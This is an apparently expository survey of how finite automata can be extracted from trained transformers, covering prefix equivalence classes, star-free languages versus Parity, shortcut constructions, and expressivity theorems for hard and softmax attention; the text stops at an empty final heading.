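# Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers

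## Automata, prefixes and attention

A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, reads a string of symbols from left to right and keeps track only of which state it is in, from a fixed list. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, reads the same kind of string but has no list of states and no current state. Researchers have nevertheless trained small transformers on problems that a finite-state machine solves perfectly, then tried to recover the machine from the trained network. Whether they can depends on what serves as the state inside a transformer.

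These problems are appealing because the correct machine for each is known. In the lecture notes *Automata, languages, and grammars*, Moore (2019) describes the problems that finite automata solve as almost trivial by the standards of ordinary computing, but adds that theorists understand exactly which problems those are. Researchers can therefore compare a machine extracted from a network with the correct one, state by state, whereas a network trained on English text has no known correct machine to compare against.

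### States as classes of prefixes

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, for instance 0 and 1. A *language* is any set of finite strings over an alphabet, and it may include the empty string, written ε. A *deterministic finite automaton* consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a *transition function* δ, which gives the next state δ(q, a) from the current state q and one symbol a. The automaton accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state, and otherwise rejects it. A language is *regular* if some automaton of this kind accepts all the strings in it and no others. (Equivalently, the regular languages are those that one can build from single symbols, ε and the empty set by union, concatenation and the star, which means "repeat any number of times, including zero".)

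The language $(01)^*$ contains ε, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. Its automaton needs three states. The start state is the only accepting one. A 0 leads from there to a second state, "after a 0", and a 1 leads back. Every other move ends in a *dead state*, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. Seven short prefixes lead to these states as follows.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 | Prefixes that end here |
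|---|---|---|---|
| start (accepting) | after a 0 | dead | ε, 01 |
| after a 0 | dead | start | 0, 010 |
| dead | dead | dead | 1, 00, 011 |

The prefixes ε and 01 share a row because, whatever continuation is added to both, either both results are in the language or neither is. The prefixes ε and 0 differ because adding a 1 to ε gives 1, which is not in the language, while adding a 1 to 0 gives 01, which is. Two tests are enough to sort all seven prefixes. The first is whether the prefix is already in the language, and only ε and 01 pass. The second is whether it is in the language after a single 1 is added, and only 0 and 010 pass. The prefixes 1, 00 and 011 fail both tests and will fail every other, because no later symbol can repair a leading 1 or a doubled symbol.

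Moore defines two prefixes u and v as equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation w, uw is in L exactly when vw is. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation divides all prefixes into finitely many classes, and the smallest automaton for the language has one state per class. This *minimal* automaton is unique apart from the names of its states.

For the proof, suppose two prefixes bring an automaton for L to the same state. The automaton then accepts the same continuations of both, so the prefixes are equivalent. An automaton for L therefore has at least as many states as L has classes. Conversely, the classes can serve as the states. Adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes gives two equivalent prefixes, so the transition function can send the class of u, on symbol a, to the class of ua. The language of strings with some number of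 0s followed by equally many 1s fails the test. The prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on all need different endings, so there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton recognizes the language.

From here on, an *automaton state* means one of these classes. The definition depends only on which prefixes some continuation can distinguish, so it applies to a transformer as well as to a machine whose state is visible. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a thesis on recurrent networks, notes that classical algorithms for identifying an automaton rely heavily on the same relation. A working device may also draw finer distinctions than it needs. A four-state automaton that keeps ε apart from 01 can still recognise $(01)^*$, and the extra state can't be detected from its answers alone. Finding two clusters of activations in a network where the theorem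 requires only one therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake.

### Star-free languages, Parity and brackets

Some regular languages are harder for transformers than others, and the most important division in this literature is between star-free languages and the rest. A *star-free* language is a regular language that can be defined with union, concatenation and complement, without the star operation. Many star-free languages are nonetheless usually written with a star. The simplest example, given in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026), is Σ\*, the set of all strings, which is the complement of the empty set. The language $(01)^*$ is also star-free, because it contains exactly the strings that do not begin with 1, do not end with 0, and do not contain 00 or 11, and each of those conditions is a complement. In their survey *What Formal Languages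 Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) recall an older result that the star-free languages are the ones definable in first-order logic, that is, by statements about which symbols are at which positions and which positions come earlier.

The language $(00)^*$, the strings of 0s of even length, resembles $(01)^*$ but is not star-free. A string of seven 0s has no local defect and is excluded only because its length is odd. Checking this requires counting modulo two, and a star-free language never requires counting modulo a number.

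*Parity*, the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones, is the standard example of this harder kind. It contains 0111 but not 0110. Its automaton has two states, even and odd, and no dead state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, uses the name for the strings with an even number of ones, which changes only the accepting state. Hahn calls Parity in some sense the simplest regular language that is not star-free, so a failure on it is more significant than the small size of its automaton suggests.

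The *bounded Dyck languages* consist of strings of well-nested brackets up to a fixed depth. If 0 is an opening bracket and 1 a closing one, then $(01)^*$ is D1, the language of depth at most one, and 0011 is in D2 but not in D1. The automaton for D4 has six states: one for each current depth from zero to four, and a dead state for strings that close a bracket too early or nest too deep. It counts only up to a fixed limit and never modulo anything, and Strobl and colleagues list the bounded Dyck languages as star-free. Without a depth limit, each depth would need its own state, so the language would not be regular.

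### Three training tasks, one automaton

Experimenters train transformers to answer different questions about a language, which makes their results look less comparable than they are. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses *Moore machines* to organize the usual tasks. A Moore machine (named after Edward F. Moore, not the author of the lecture notes) is a finite automaton in which every state has an output label from a finite set. An ordinary finite automaton is a Moore machine with two labels, accept and reject.

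In *state prediction* the network must name the state that a prefix reaches. *Membership* asks only whether the prefix is itself a string of the language. The third task, *next valid symbols*, asks which symbols could come next without ruling out every accepted string, and whether the string could end at this point. For a binary alphabet the answer is three bits, one each for 0, 1 and "end". On $(01)^*$ the tasks label the states like this:

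| State | State prediction | Membership | Next valid symbols (0, 1, end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | accept | 101 |
| after a 0 | after a 0 | reject | 010 |
| dead | dead | reject | 000 |

The arrows between the states are the same in all three columns, but the columns differ in how much a single label reveals about the state. In state prediction, the label identifies the state. Membership gives "after a 0" and "dead" the same label, and their labels differ only once a 1 follows. Next valid symbols separates all three states of $(01)^*$, but it does not separate states in general. In D4, the depths one, two and three all get the label 110, since another bracket may open, one may close, and the string may not end. A network could therefore label the prefixes 0, 00 and 000 correctly without distinguishing their depths. Appending two more opening brackets to each prefix would reveal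 this, because the correct labels are then 110, 010 and 000.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered an automaton's language if its next-symbol predictions are valid and complete after every valid prefix. But a model can score just short of perfect on this test and have learned almost none of the states. In the paper's example, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is valid as long as its column has room. When the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that picks a column at random still makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states.

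### One step at a time, or the whole prefix at once

The transition function handles one symbol. Apply it repeatedly from the start state and it yields a second function, the *generalised transition function*, which maps a whole prefix to the state it reaches. If $\hat\delta(u)$ is the state after prefix u, then

$$\hat\delta(\varepsilon)=q_0,\qquad \hat\delta(ua)=\delta(\hat\delta(u),a).$$

On input 010, the automaton moves from start to "after a 0", back to start, and to "after a 0" again. But the generalised transition function only maps prefixes to states, so a device can compute it without going through the intermediate states. For $(01)^*$, a device can check whether the prefix begins with 1 or contains two equal neighbours, in which case the state is "dead". Otherwise, the state is "after a 0" if the last symbol is 0, and "start" if the last symbol is 1 or the prefix is empty. These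 checks can run in any order or all at once.

A recurrent neural network works in the first way. In the notation of *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024), each layer takes the current symbol's representation and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and returns a new hidden state $h_t$. This has the form of a transition function, with a vector in place of a named state. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) observe in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that on Parity, an LSTM (a common recurrent network) can flip between two hidden values at every 1 and ignore the 0s.

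### Inside a causally masked transformer

A transformer starts by turning each symbol of the string into a vector, usually adding a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. It then passes all these vectors through a fixed number of layers. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Leaving out normalisation and scaling factors, and with a single attention head, one layer computes

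$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)},$$

$$x_i^{(\ell)}=x_i^{(\ell-1)}+a_i+\mathrm{MLP}\big(x_i^{(\ell-1)}+a_i\big).$$

The query $q_i$, key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ are linear functions of $x_i^{(\ell-1)}$, the vector that enters the layer. The first line is *attention*, which compares the query at position i with the key at every position j ≤ i and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. The restriction j ≤ i is the *causal mask*, which keeps later symbols from influencing earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Real models run several attention heads in parallel and sum their outputs. Heads and MLPs only add to the vector at a position, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The *prefix representation*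 is the activation vector at the last position of a prefix, at some stated layer, and is the closest thing a transformer has to a summary of the prefix.

In these equations, no position can use a result that the same layer computes at another position. The key and value at position j in layer ℓ come from $x_j^{(\ell-1)}$, the vector at that position before layer ℓ updates it, so position j+1 can use the updated vector no earlier than layer ℓ+1. Suppose a transformer tried to simulate the automaton for Parity step by step, and layer 1 put the right state into the vector at position 1. Position 2 could use that state in layer 2, position 3 could use the next state in layer 3, and a twelve-layer model would run out of layers after twelve symbols. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu's central complaint in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) is that each updated state has to sit deeper in the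 stack than the one before, until it reaches the top. They grant that this problem doesn't arise when a layer can compute the result of the whole chain of updates directly from the prefix, as it can for $(01)^*$.

A small change adds the missing connection. In *The Recurrent Transformer*, Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) compute the key and value that later positions use from a layer's output instead of its input. Position j+1 can then attend to the same layer's output at position j, and they show that if attention concentrates on the previous position, the layer carries out a recurrent update. However, the layer's keys and values must be computed one position at a time, while a standard transformer can compute them for the whole string in parallel.

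A standard transformer does carry information forward. When it processes a string symbol by symbol, it keeps the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, and *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) allows that a causal transformer can take a recurrent form in this sense. But this cache grows, because each new position adds a key-value pair at every layer. In the setting of *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026), the cache is the model's only memory of the distant past. An automaton for $(01)^*$ needs less than two bits of memory, however long the string gets. It is in the same state after 01 and after 0101, whereas the transformer's cache has entries for two positions in the first case and four in the second. The cache is a record of the prefix, and the transformer still has to compute the state from it at every position.

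### What extraction from recurrent networks relied on

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. They found the transitions by taking a sample vector from each region and feeding the network one more symbol. They then used the resulting machine to check the candidate automata produced by L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to queries. A transformer has no vector that, together with the next symbol, determines the next vector, so transitions found this way would not be well defined.

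Half of the correspondence between recurrent networks and Moore machines carries over to transformers. Adriaensen and Maene take the prefix representation just before the output layer as their state space, and the output layer then corresponds to the Moore machine's labels, as it does in a recurrent network. For the other half, they propose that the whole computation from prefix to representation simulates the generalised transition function, with attention letting every earlier symbol affect the result directly.

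The substitution loses a property of recurrent networks, which must treat two prefixes identically from then on if both produce the same hidden vector. A transformer can give two prefixes the same final-layer vector and still treat them differently at the next symbol, because the next position attends to the prefixes' representations in lower layers, which can differ.

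## How a transformer can compute a state without storing one

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, look for transformers that track an automaton's state without using one layer per symbol. They call a family of networks a *shortcut* if it gives the right state at every position while its depth grows more slowly than the string length T. They also want the width to grow at most polynomially, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer for every possible string. Their shortcuts rely on looking up earlier symbols, counting symbols, and composing functions on states.

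### Looking up the symbol that matters

Some automata only remember the last thing they were told. Suppose each symbol either names a state, and the automaton goes there whatever state it was in, or is a blank ⊥ that changes nothing. After a⊥b⊥⊥ the state is b, because b is the most recent symbol that isn't blank. One attention head can find that symbol if its score for position j is

$$c\left(\frac{j}{T}-\mathbb{1}[\sigma_j=\bot]\right).$$

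The term j/T makes later positions score higher than earlier ones, and the penalty of 1 puts every blank below every non-blank. Softmax still leaves a little weight on the lower-scoring positions. Liu and colleagues set c to about T log(|Q|T), where |Q| is the number of states, which makes the leftover weight small enough for the MLP to round away. Each blank has the start state as its value, so a string of only blanks also gives the right answer. The construction uses one layer and one head.

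When the last k symbols determine the state, a transformer can use a separate attention head to retrieve each symbol, and the MLP can then look up the state for that combination in a table. The language $(01)^*$ needs lookups in two layers. In the first layer, a head retrieves the previous symbol, and the MLP flags a doubled symbol or a leading 1. In the second layer, a head searches the whole prefix for a flag. If there is none, the last symbol determines the state.

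Here the activations contain the state itself, but only after the second layer. On 0010, the flag is at position 2. After the first layer, position 4 has only the information that a 0 follows a 1. This is also true of the last position of 010, which has a different state, "after a 0".

### Counting

If a head's scores are all equal, it averages the values over the prefix. When each 1 has the value 1 and each 0 has the value 0, the average is the fraction of ones, which is 3/4 for 1011. This fraction doesn't determine the number of ones, or even whether that number is odd or even. For example, 10 and 1100 both give 1/2, but 10 has one 1 and 1100 has two.

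Liu and colleagues fix this by putting an additional position in front of the string, which soaks up part of the attention. At position t they give it the weight 2T − t before normalisation, while each real symbol has weight 1. The total is always 2T, so the head outputs the number of ones divided by 2T at every position, and the MLP has to turn this number into a state. If the question is whether there are at least three ones, two hidden units suffice. Parity is more expensive, because the answer changes with every additional 1. An MLP with ordinary ReLU units handles it by building a separate bump for each possible count, at four units per bump. The bound for counting modulo n is 4nT hidden units, or 800 for Parity on strings of length 100. (A periodic activation function such as the sine removes the dependence on length.)

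In this construction, prefixes with three ones and prefixes with five have different activations after the attention step, even though both counts are odd. The state appears only after the MLP.

A transformer can also combine counting with lookup. Suppose a walker on a line of S+1 cells, numbered 0 to S, moves left or right with each symbol and stays put when a wall blocks the move. A running total of the moves can give the wrong cell because it includes blocked moves. With three cells and a start at 0, the moves right, right, right, left give a total of 2, but the walker is in cell 1 because the wall blocked the third move. Adding the total since the last contact with a wall to that wall's position gives the correct cell. Here the walker was at the right wall, in cell 2, after the third move and has taken one step left since.

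The hard part is finding that last contact without simulating the walk. Liu and colleagues show that the S+1 most recent distinct values of the running total are enough to find it. In this example, those values are 2, 3 and 1. When the total climbs from 1 to 3, a walker with only three cells must end up against the right wall, so the last contact was where the total reached 3. Two attention layers suffice for any number of cells, but the MLPs must get deeper or much wider as cells are added, unless the network can also take maxima.

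### Composing functions, with Parity as the example

The most general construction doesn't try to work out any intermediate state. It treats each symbol as a function that takes a state and returns the next one. In Parity, the symbol 1 is the function "flip", which exchanges even and odd, and 0 is "keep". Two neighbouring functions can be composed into one function for the two-symbol segment, without knowing the state in which the segment starts. Composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter, and a tree can do the work in place of a chain. For 1011:

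```
                 flip                  1011
               /      \
           flip        keep            10 and 11
          /    \      /    \
       flip   keep  flip   flip
        1      0     1      1
```

Flip followed by keep is flip, and flip followed by flip is keep. At the top, these two results combine to give flip again. Applying flip to the start state, even, gives odd, which is correct for a string with three ones.

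*Certified Split Points for Parallel Lexing* (2026) credits this idea, which is older than transformers, to Hillis and Steele, who recovered the state after every character of a text in a single parallel pass. A transformer must also compute the state after every prefix, and it can evaluate all the trees at once. In layer ℓ, each position combines its own function with the one stored $2^{\ell-1}$ positions back.

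| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | flip (1) | keep (0) | flip (1) | flip (1) |
| After layer 1 | flip (1) | flip (10) | flip (01) | keep (11) |
| After layer 2 | flip (1) | flip (10) | keep (101) | flip (1011) |
| State from even | odd | odd | even | odd |

The brackets show which segment each function covers. After layer 1, position 3 has the function for 01 and no information about the first symbol. The state at position 3 is even, but an observer would find "flip" there.

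Liu and colleagues store a function as a list of its values. If even is 1 and odd is 2, flip is the vector [2 1] and keep is [1 2]. Each layer has two heads. One attends to the current position and the other to the position the required distance back. The construction encodes positions as points on a circle, so a rotation by a fixed angle picks out the position at a fixed distance. The MLP then composes the two lists. This works for every finite automaton in $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers, where $T$ is the number of symbols, so 100 symbols need seven layers and 1,000 need ten. The network has to track where every possible starting state would lead, even though the automaton starts in only one.

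Composition can greatly reduce the width a counter needs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) splits a count modulo n into separate counts modulo the prime powers that divide n. Counting modulo 12 becomes counting modulo 4 and modulo 3, and the MLP needs 36 hidden units regardless of string length. At length 100, this network has seven layers, while the one-layer counter described earlier would need up to 4,800 hidden units.

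### One set of weights for every length

The network of Liu and colleagues has to be rebuilt for each string length. As strings get longer, the points on the circle get closer together, and attention needs larger weights to distinguish them. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the query and key weights have to grow in proportion to n log n for strings of up to n symbols.

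Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that fixed weights are enough if the network may repeat its layers. For each regular language they construct a block of eight layers, run it $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times, and add nine final layers. Their tree is sparser than the one in the table because each round keeps a composed function at only every second remaining position and erases the rest. A special end marker after the string collects any segment left unpaired. On 101, the end marker first collects the flip from the last 1, then the flip from 10, and composes them into keep. Most ordinary symbol positions are empty in the later rounds, so finding the state after each prefix would require putting an end marker there and reading the result at the marker.

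If the layers needn't be identical, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ of them suffice, so a 32-layer transformer can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, the results without rounding the logarithm up.) These figures hold for some setting of the weights, which training may not find, and they assume an idealised attention that is split evenly among the top-scoring positions.

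### When depth need not grow at all

One layer was enough for Parity at any fixed length, so logarithmic depth is sometimes more than needed. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem explains how often this happens. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) states, roughly, that a feed-forward cascade of simple components can emulate any finite automaton. Each component reads the input symbol and the states of only the components before it. Some components are flip-flops, which remember the last reset, and a transformer can handle these by lookup. The others are groups, in which each symbol permutes the component's states and so loses no information. Many groups break down further into counters modulo a prime, which a transformer can handle by counting.

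Because later components don't affect earlier ones, a transformer can compute the states one component at a time, each at all positions, before moving to the next. For example, suppose a car moves around a ring of four places, where "advance" moves it one place and "reverse" flips its direction. The parity of the number of reversals so far determines the direction. Once the transformer has computed the direction at every position, each "advance" becomes +1 or −1, and the car's place is its starting place plus the sum of these moves, modulo 4. After advance, reverse, advance, advance, the moves are +1, −1 and −1, so a car that started at place 0 is at place 3. The direction would appear in the activations some layers before the place.

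If a symbol can reset a counter to zero, a head also looks up the running count at the last reset, and the MLP subtracts it from the current count.

Liu and colleagues use the theorem to construct a transformer with depth of order |Q|² log |Q|, whatever the string length. The construction requires the automaton to be *solvable*, meaning that all the groups in its cascade break down into prime counters. Automata for star-free languages qualify because they contain no groups. The smallest group that doesn't break down this way is A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Suppose five cups stand in a row, one of them hides a ball, and each symbol swaps two cups. An automaton tracking the ball needs only five states, but the swaps generate all 120 permutations of the cups, including those in A5. For automata that are not solvable, constant depth with polynomial width is impossible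 unless a standard conjecture in circuit complexity is false, but composition in a tree still works.

The bounds are too large to be practical. The cascade can have $2^{|Q|}$ components, and the width grows faster than exponentially in |Q| and still grows with T because of the ReLU counters. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the decomposition for a given automaton.

### What training finds

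Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict the states of 19 automata on random strings of 100 symbols. There are far too many such strings to memorise. The table gives the percentage of positions where the predicted state was correct on new strings of the same length, for the best of 20 runs.

| Automaton | 2 layers | 6 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
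| Two types of bracket, depth at most four | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Car on a ring of four | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Even permutations of four objects (A4) | 35.4 | 82.3 | 100 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A5) | 23.1 | 98.8 | 100 |
| All permutations of five objects (S5) | 11.8 | 28.4 | 99.9 |

For each of the 19 automata, the best run scored above 99 per cent at some depth. Typical runs can be much less accurate. On Parity with eight layers, the best run scored 99.7 per cent, but the median run scored 84.9. The score is also an average over positions, so 99 per cent could mean one mistake in every string.

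Harder groups tend to need more layers, broadly in line with the theory, but A4 is an exception. It's solvable and a subgroup of A5, yet it needed ten layers to pass 99 per cent accuracy, while A5 needed seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5's 60 labels may give the network more to learn from. The depth at which training succeeds is therefore a poor guide to whether a constant-depth solution exists.

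Merrill and Sabharwal measured depth against length more directly. They trained transformers on A5 with strings of up to 1,024 symbols and recorded how far into the string the best model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Across seven depths from 6 to 24 layers, doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers. Their proof needs 4 layers per doubling, or 8 if the layers repeat, so the agreement is close. Width helped much less, and doubling it at six layers added only about seven symbols. These results fit what we would expect if the models compose functions in a tree, but the slope alone can't show which algorithm they use. Stronger evidence would have to come from interventions on the activations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) still treats as open the question of when training favours algebraic shortcuts like the car's over step-by-step or tree-like composition.

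The clearest evidence of a mechanism comes from the walker. In a trained four-layer model with nine cells, Liu and colleagues found first-layer heads that spread their attention evenly, as a running total requires, and last-layer heads that concentrated on moments when the walker was at a wall and put no weight on anything earlier. These patterns match the two-layer construction well, but Liu and colleagues show only a few of them and don't claim that the networks implement the proofs.

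For Parity, the transformers' mistakes are evidence that they count the ones. Trained on strings of 40 symbols with ones and zeros equally likely, they did badly on strings of the same length with unusually many or few ones. An MLP that has memorised the answer for each count would fail in this way, because it has no answer for counts it rarely saw. An LSTM trained on the same task made no errors. Low counts were harder than high ones, which makes sense given that a low count in training nearly always occurs near the start of a string. When the researchers shifted the position numbers at random during training, performance on low counts improved significantly.

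Accuracy on both Parity and brackets also fell sharply for strings longer than 40 symbols. Random shifts helped here too but didn't solve the problem, so unfamiliar position numbers can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues solved it by making the transformer behave like a recurrent network. They had it write down each predicted state before reading the next symbol, and they biased its attention towards recent positions. With both changes it stayed accurate on longer strings, but needed one sequential step per symbol. Writing the states down made no difference without the bias, since the network could still use its shortcut instead of the written states.

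### Where one vector per state would appear

A researcher might collect prefix representations at some layer and look for one tight cluster per automaton state. If the network uses lookup, these clusters should appear in any layer after the last lookup. If it counts, they can appear only after the MLP, and even there the count may separate prefixes that share a state. The residual stream is a sum, so a count written by an earlier step stays there unless a later step subtracts it. The hand-built networks avoid this by leaving out the residual connections or by erasing values they no longer need. There is no obvious reason for a trained network to erase the count if its output layer can produce the right answer with the count still present. Prefixes with three and five ones could then remain apart in the last layer, with the state visible only along certain directions.

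Composition raises a different difficulty, which Parity hides because it has exactly as many functions as states. The language $(01)^*$ has three states but six functions:

| Prefix | From start | From "after a 0" | From dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | start | after a 0 | dead |
| 01 | start | dead | dead |
| 0 | after a 0 | dead | dead |
| 1 | dead | start | dead |
| 10 | dead | after a 0 | dead |
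| 00 | dead | dead | dead |

The automaton begins in the start state, so only the first column of results matters, and the last three prefixes are all dead. A network that stores whole functions would still give them three different vectors. If the network also composes in the start state, as a constant function placed before the first symbol, every entry in a row equals the first one and the six vectors reduce to three. Liu and colleagues do this with padding, and *Learning through Internalization* does it with an extra layer.

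Even then, the right layer depends on the length of the prefix. After three layers of composition, each position covers itself and the seven before it, enough to reach the start state for prefixes of up to seven symbols. On Parity, those prefixes would form two clusters, even and odd. A prefix of 20 symbols would fall in one of two other clusters, "flip" or "keep", depending on the parity of its last eight symbols, which in a random string is independent of the prefix's state. A search for one vector per state should therefore start at the last layer, where composition has reached the beginning of every prefix the network can handle.

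## Which automata a transformer can realise, and how large they get

Several of the constructions in the previous section need a new network for each string length. A single automaton handles strings of any length, so theorists ask which automata a single transformer with fixed weights can match on all of them. The answer depends on the model of attention, the numerical precision and the position encoding. Theorems that seem to contradict each other usually differ in one of these assumptions.

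### Hard attention and star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study simplified transformers in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost candidate. The mask is strict, so a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and there are no position encodings. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Such a transformer can therefore match the automaton for $(01)^*$ or D4 on strings of any length, but none can do so for Parity or $(00)^*$.

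The proof uses linear temporal logic, which defines exactly the star-free languages. Its main operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" holds at a position if ψ held somewhere earlier and φ has held at every position in between. For instance, "0 since #" holds at the last position of #000 but not at the last position of #010. A head can evaluate this formula by attending to the most recent earlier position where ψ holds or φ fails, and checking whether ψ holds there.

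Hard attention also limits how many different vectors the network can produce, because a head copies one vector instead of averaging many. With a binary alphabet and one head per layer, each position in the first layer combines one of two symbol vectors with one of two copied vectors, or with none if it is the first position. The first layer can therefore produce at most 2 × 3 = 6 different vectors, and the second at most 6 × 7 = 42. These limits hold for strings of any length, even with exact arithmetic.

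The match with automata extends to every prefix. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, show that for any hard-attention transformer there is a *counter-free* automaton (one that never counts modulo a number) whose state after each symbol determines the input to the transformer's output layer. Anyone extracting an automaton from such a network therefore knows that one exists, though it need not be minimal.

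The result changes if a position can attend to itself, as in most real transformers. Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that without position encodings, the network cannot then recognise some languages, including $(01)^*$. In 011, the second 1 can attend to the same set of vectors as the first, so both 1s have the same vector in every layer. The network must therefore give 01 and 011 the same answer, although only 01 is in the language. The languages it can still recognise are the *stutter-invariant* star-free languages, where repeating a symbol next to itself never changes whether a string belongs.

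Position encodings expand the set of languages a transformer can recognise. With periodic sine and cosine encodings, hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. This adds $(00)^*$, since an encoding that alternates between odd and even positions shows whether the string's length is even. These transformers still cannot recognise parity, because it depends on how many symbols are ones and not only on the string's length.

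### Soft attention with fixed precision

Real transformers use softmax, which spreads attention over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, analyse this case under four assumptions: numerical precision is fixed regardless of string length, the mask is strict, there are no position encodings, and the network gives its answer at a special end marker. They prove that these transformers recognise exactly the languages whose minimal automaton is *partially ordered*, meaning that it can stay in a state but never return to one it has left.

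The automaton for "contains a 0, later a 1, and later another 0" is partially ordered, because it moves through its four states in order and never returns to one it has left. The automaton for $(01)^*$ isn't, because it moves back and forth between "start" and "after a 0". The automaton for D4 isn't either, because its depth goes up and down.

Without position encodings, a softmax head's output depends on which vectors occur earlier and how often, but not on their order. Fixed precision also limits how high the head can count, because each weight rounds to zero when the head attends to too many positions. So a layer can only use facts such as "at least three earlier positions hold a 1", which stay true once they become true. Deeper layers can express some facts about order, such as that some 1 has a 0 before it, but these also stay true once they become true.

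| Attention | Mask | Position encoding | Begins with 1 | $(01)^*$ | $(00)^*$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | strict | none | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hard | includes own position | none | yes | no | no | no |
| Hard | strict | periodic sines and cosines | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax, fixed precision | strict | none | yes | no | no | no |

Li and Cotterell tested their theorem by training transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of five languages inside the predicted class, at least one of 15 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy. On $(01)^*$ and D2, which are outside the class, the best runs reached 87.7 and 83.4 per cent, while an LSTM reached 100 per cent on both. The theorem excludes these languages because precision runs out on long enough strings, but the researchers note that their test strings were too short for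 that. The failures therefore agree with the theorem but probably come from the solutions that training finds.

The training task also matters. Yang, Svete and colleagues prove that fixed-precision softmax transformers can express more languages as next-symbol predictors than as classifiers. For example, a predictor can generate exactly $(01)^*$ using only the current symbol: after a 0 it allows a 1, and after a 1 it allows a 0 or the end of the string. It never generates 00, so it doesn't need a dead state. Given 00, it still predicts a 1. An automaton extracted from its behaviour would therefore look correct if the extraction used only valid prefixes, but not if it used all prefixes.

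### A machine that only moves forward

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) construct a finite machine that reproduces a transformer's whole output vector at every position. It is a *Mealy machine*, whose output depends on both its state and the symbol it is reading, while a Moore machine's output depends only on its state. To decide whether a prefix ends in 1, a Moore machine needs two states, but a Mealy machine needs only one, because the current symbol gives the answer. For the same reason, a fixed-precision transformer can easily recognise "ends in 1" if it answers at the last symbol, but cannot if it answers at an end marker.

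The smallest such machine has one state per class of prefixes, as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Two prefixes share a state if the transformer produces the same output vectors on every continuation. This is stricter than agreeing on whether to accept or reject, so the machine can have more states than the minimal automaton for the language. Henry and colleagues prove that the machine is finite and partially ordered. Their intuition is that the transformer can add entries to its cache of keys and values but never remove them.

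The result depends on restrictive assumptions. The transformer uses softmax with a strict mask and has no position encodings or layer normalisation. All its numbers come from one finite set, and it rounds after every operation. A head must get the same sum whatever order it adds its terms in, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee. Adding enough copies of any positive number must give infinity, whereas in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic a running total of ones stops growing at 16,777,216. A head whose softmax denominator is infinite must output zero.

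The paper bounds how many times the machine can change state on a single string. For a transformer with L layers and an alphabet of s symbols, one of the bounds is

$$\binom{rL+s}{s}-1,$$

where r is the point beyond which the arithmetic no longer distinguishes larger counts. With r = 8, two layers and two symbols, the machine changes state at most 152 times. This doesn't mean that it has few states. Each state can lead to two new ones, so the bound by itself leaves room for $2^{153}-1$ states.

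The bound also implies that if two transformers of this toy size produce the same outputs on every string of up to 153 symbols, they do so on all strings. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ strings to check, and at realistic precision r is far larger than 8. Henry and colleagues say their bounds predict how the required length grows but are not a practical guide to specific numbers.

Adding heads that attend only to the last W positions removes some of the restrictions. The transformer's machine can then also remember the last LW symbols, which is enough for $(01)^*$. These heads are a rough substitute for position encodings that favour recent symbols. Trained transformers can also do better than the fixed-precision theory suggests. Henry and colleagues cite other experiments from 2026 in which transformers stayed accurate on longer strings of bounded Dyck languages, where Li and Cotterell's models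 had failed.

### Parity and permutations

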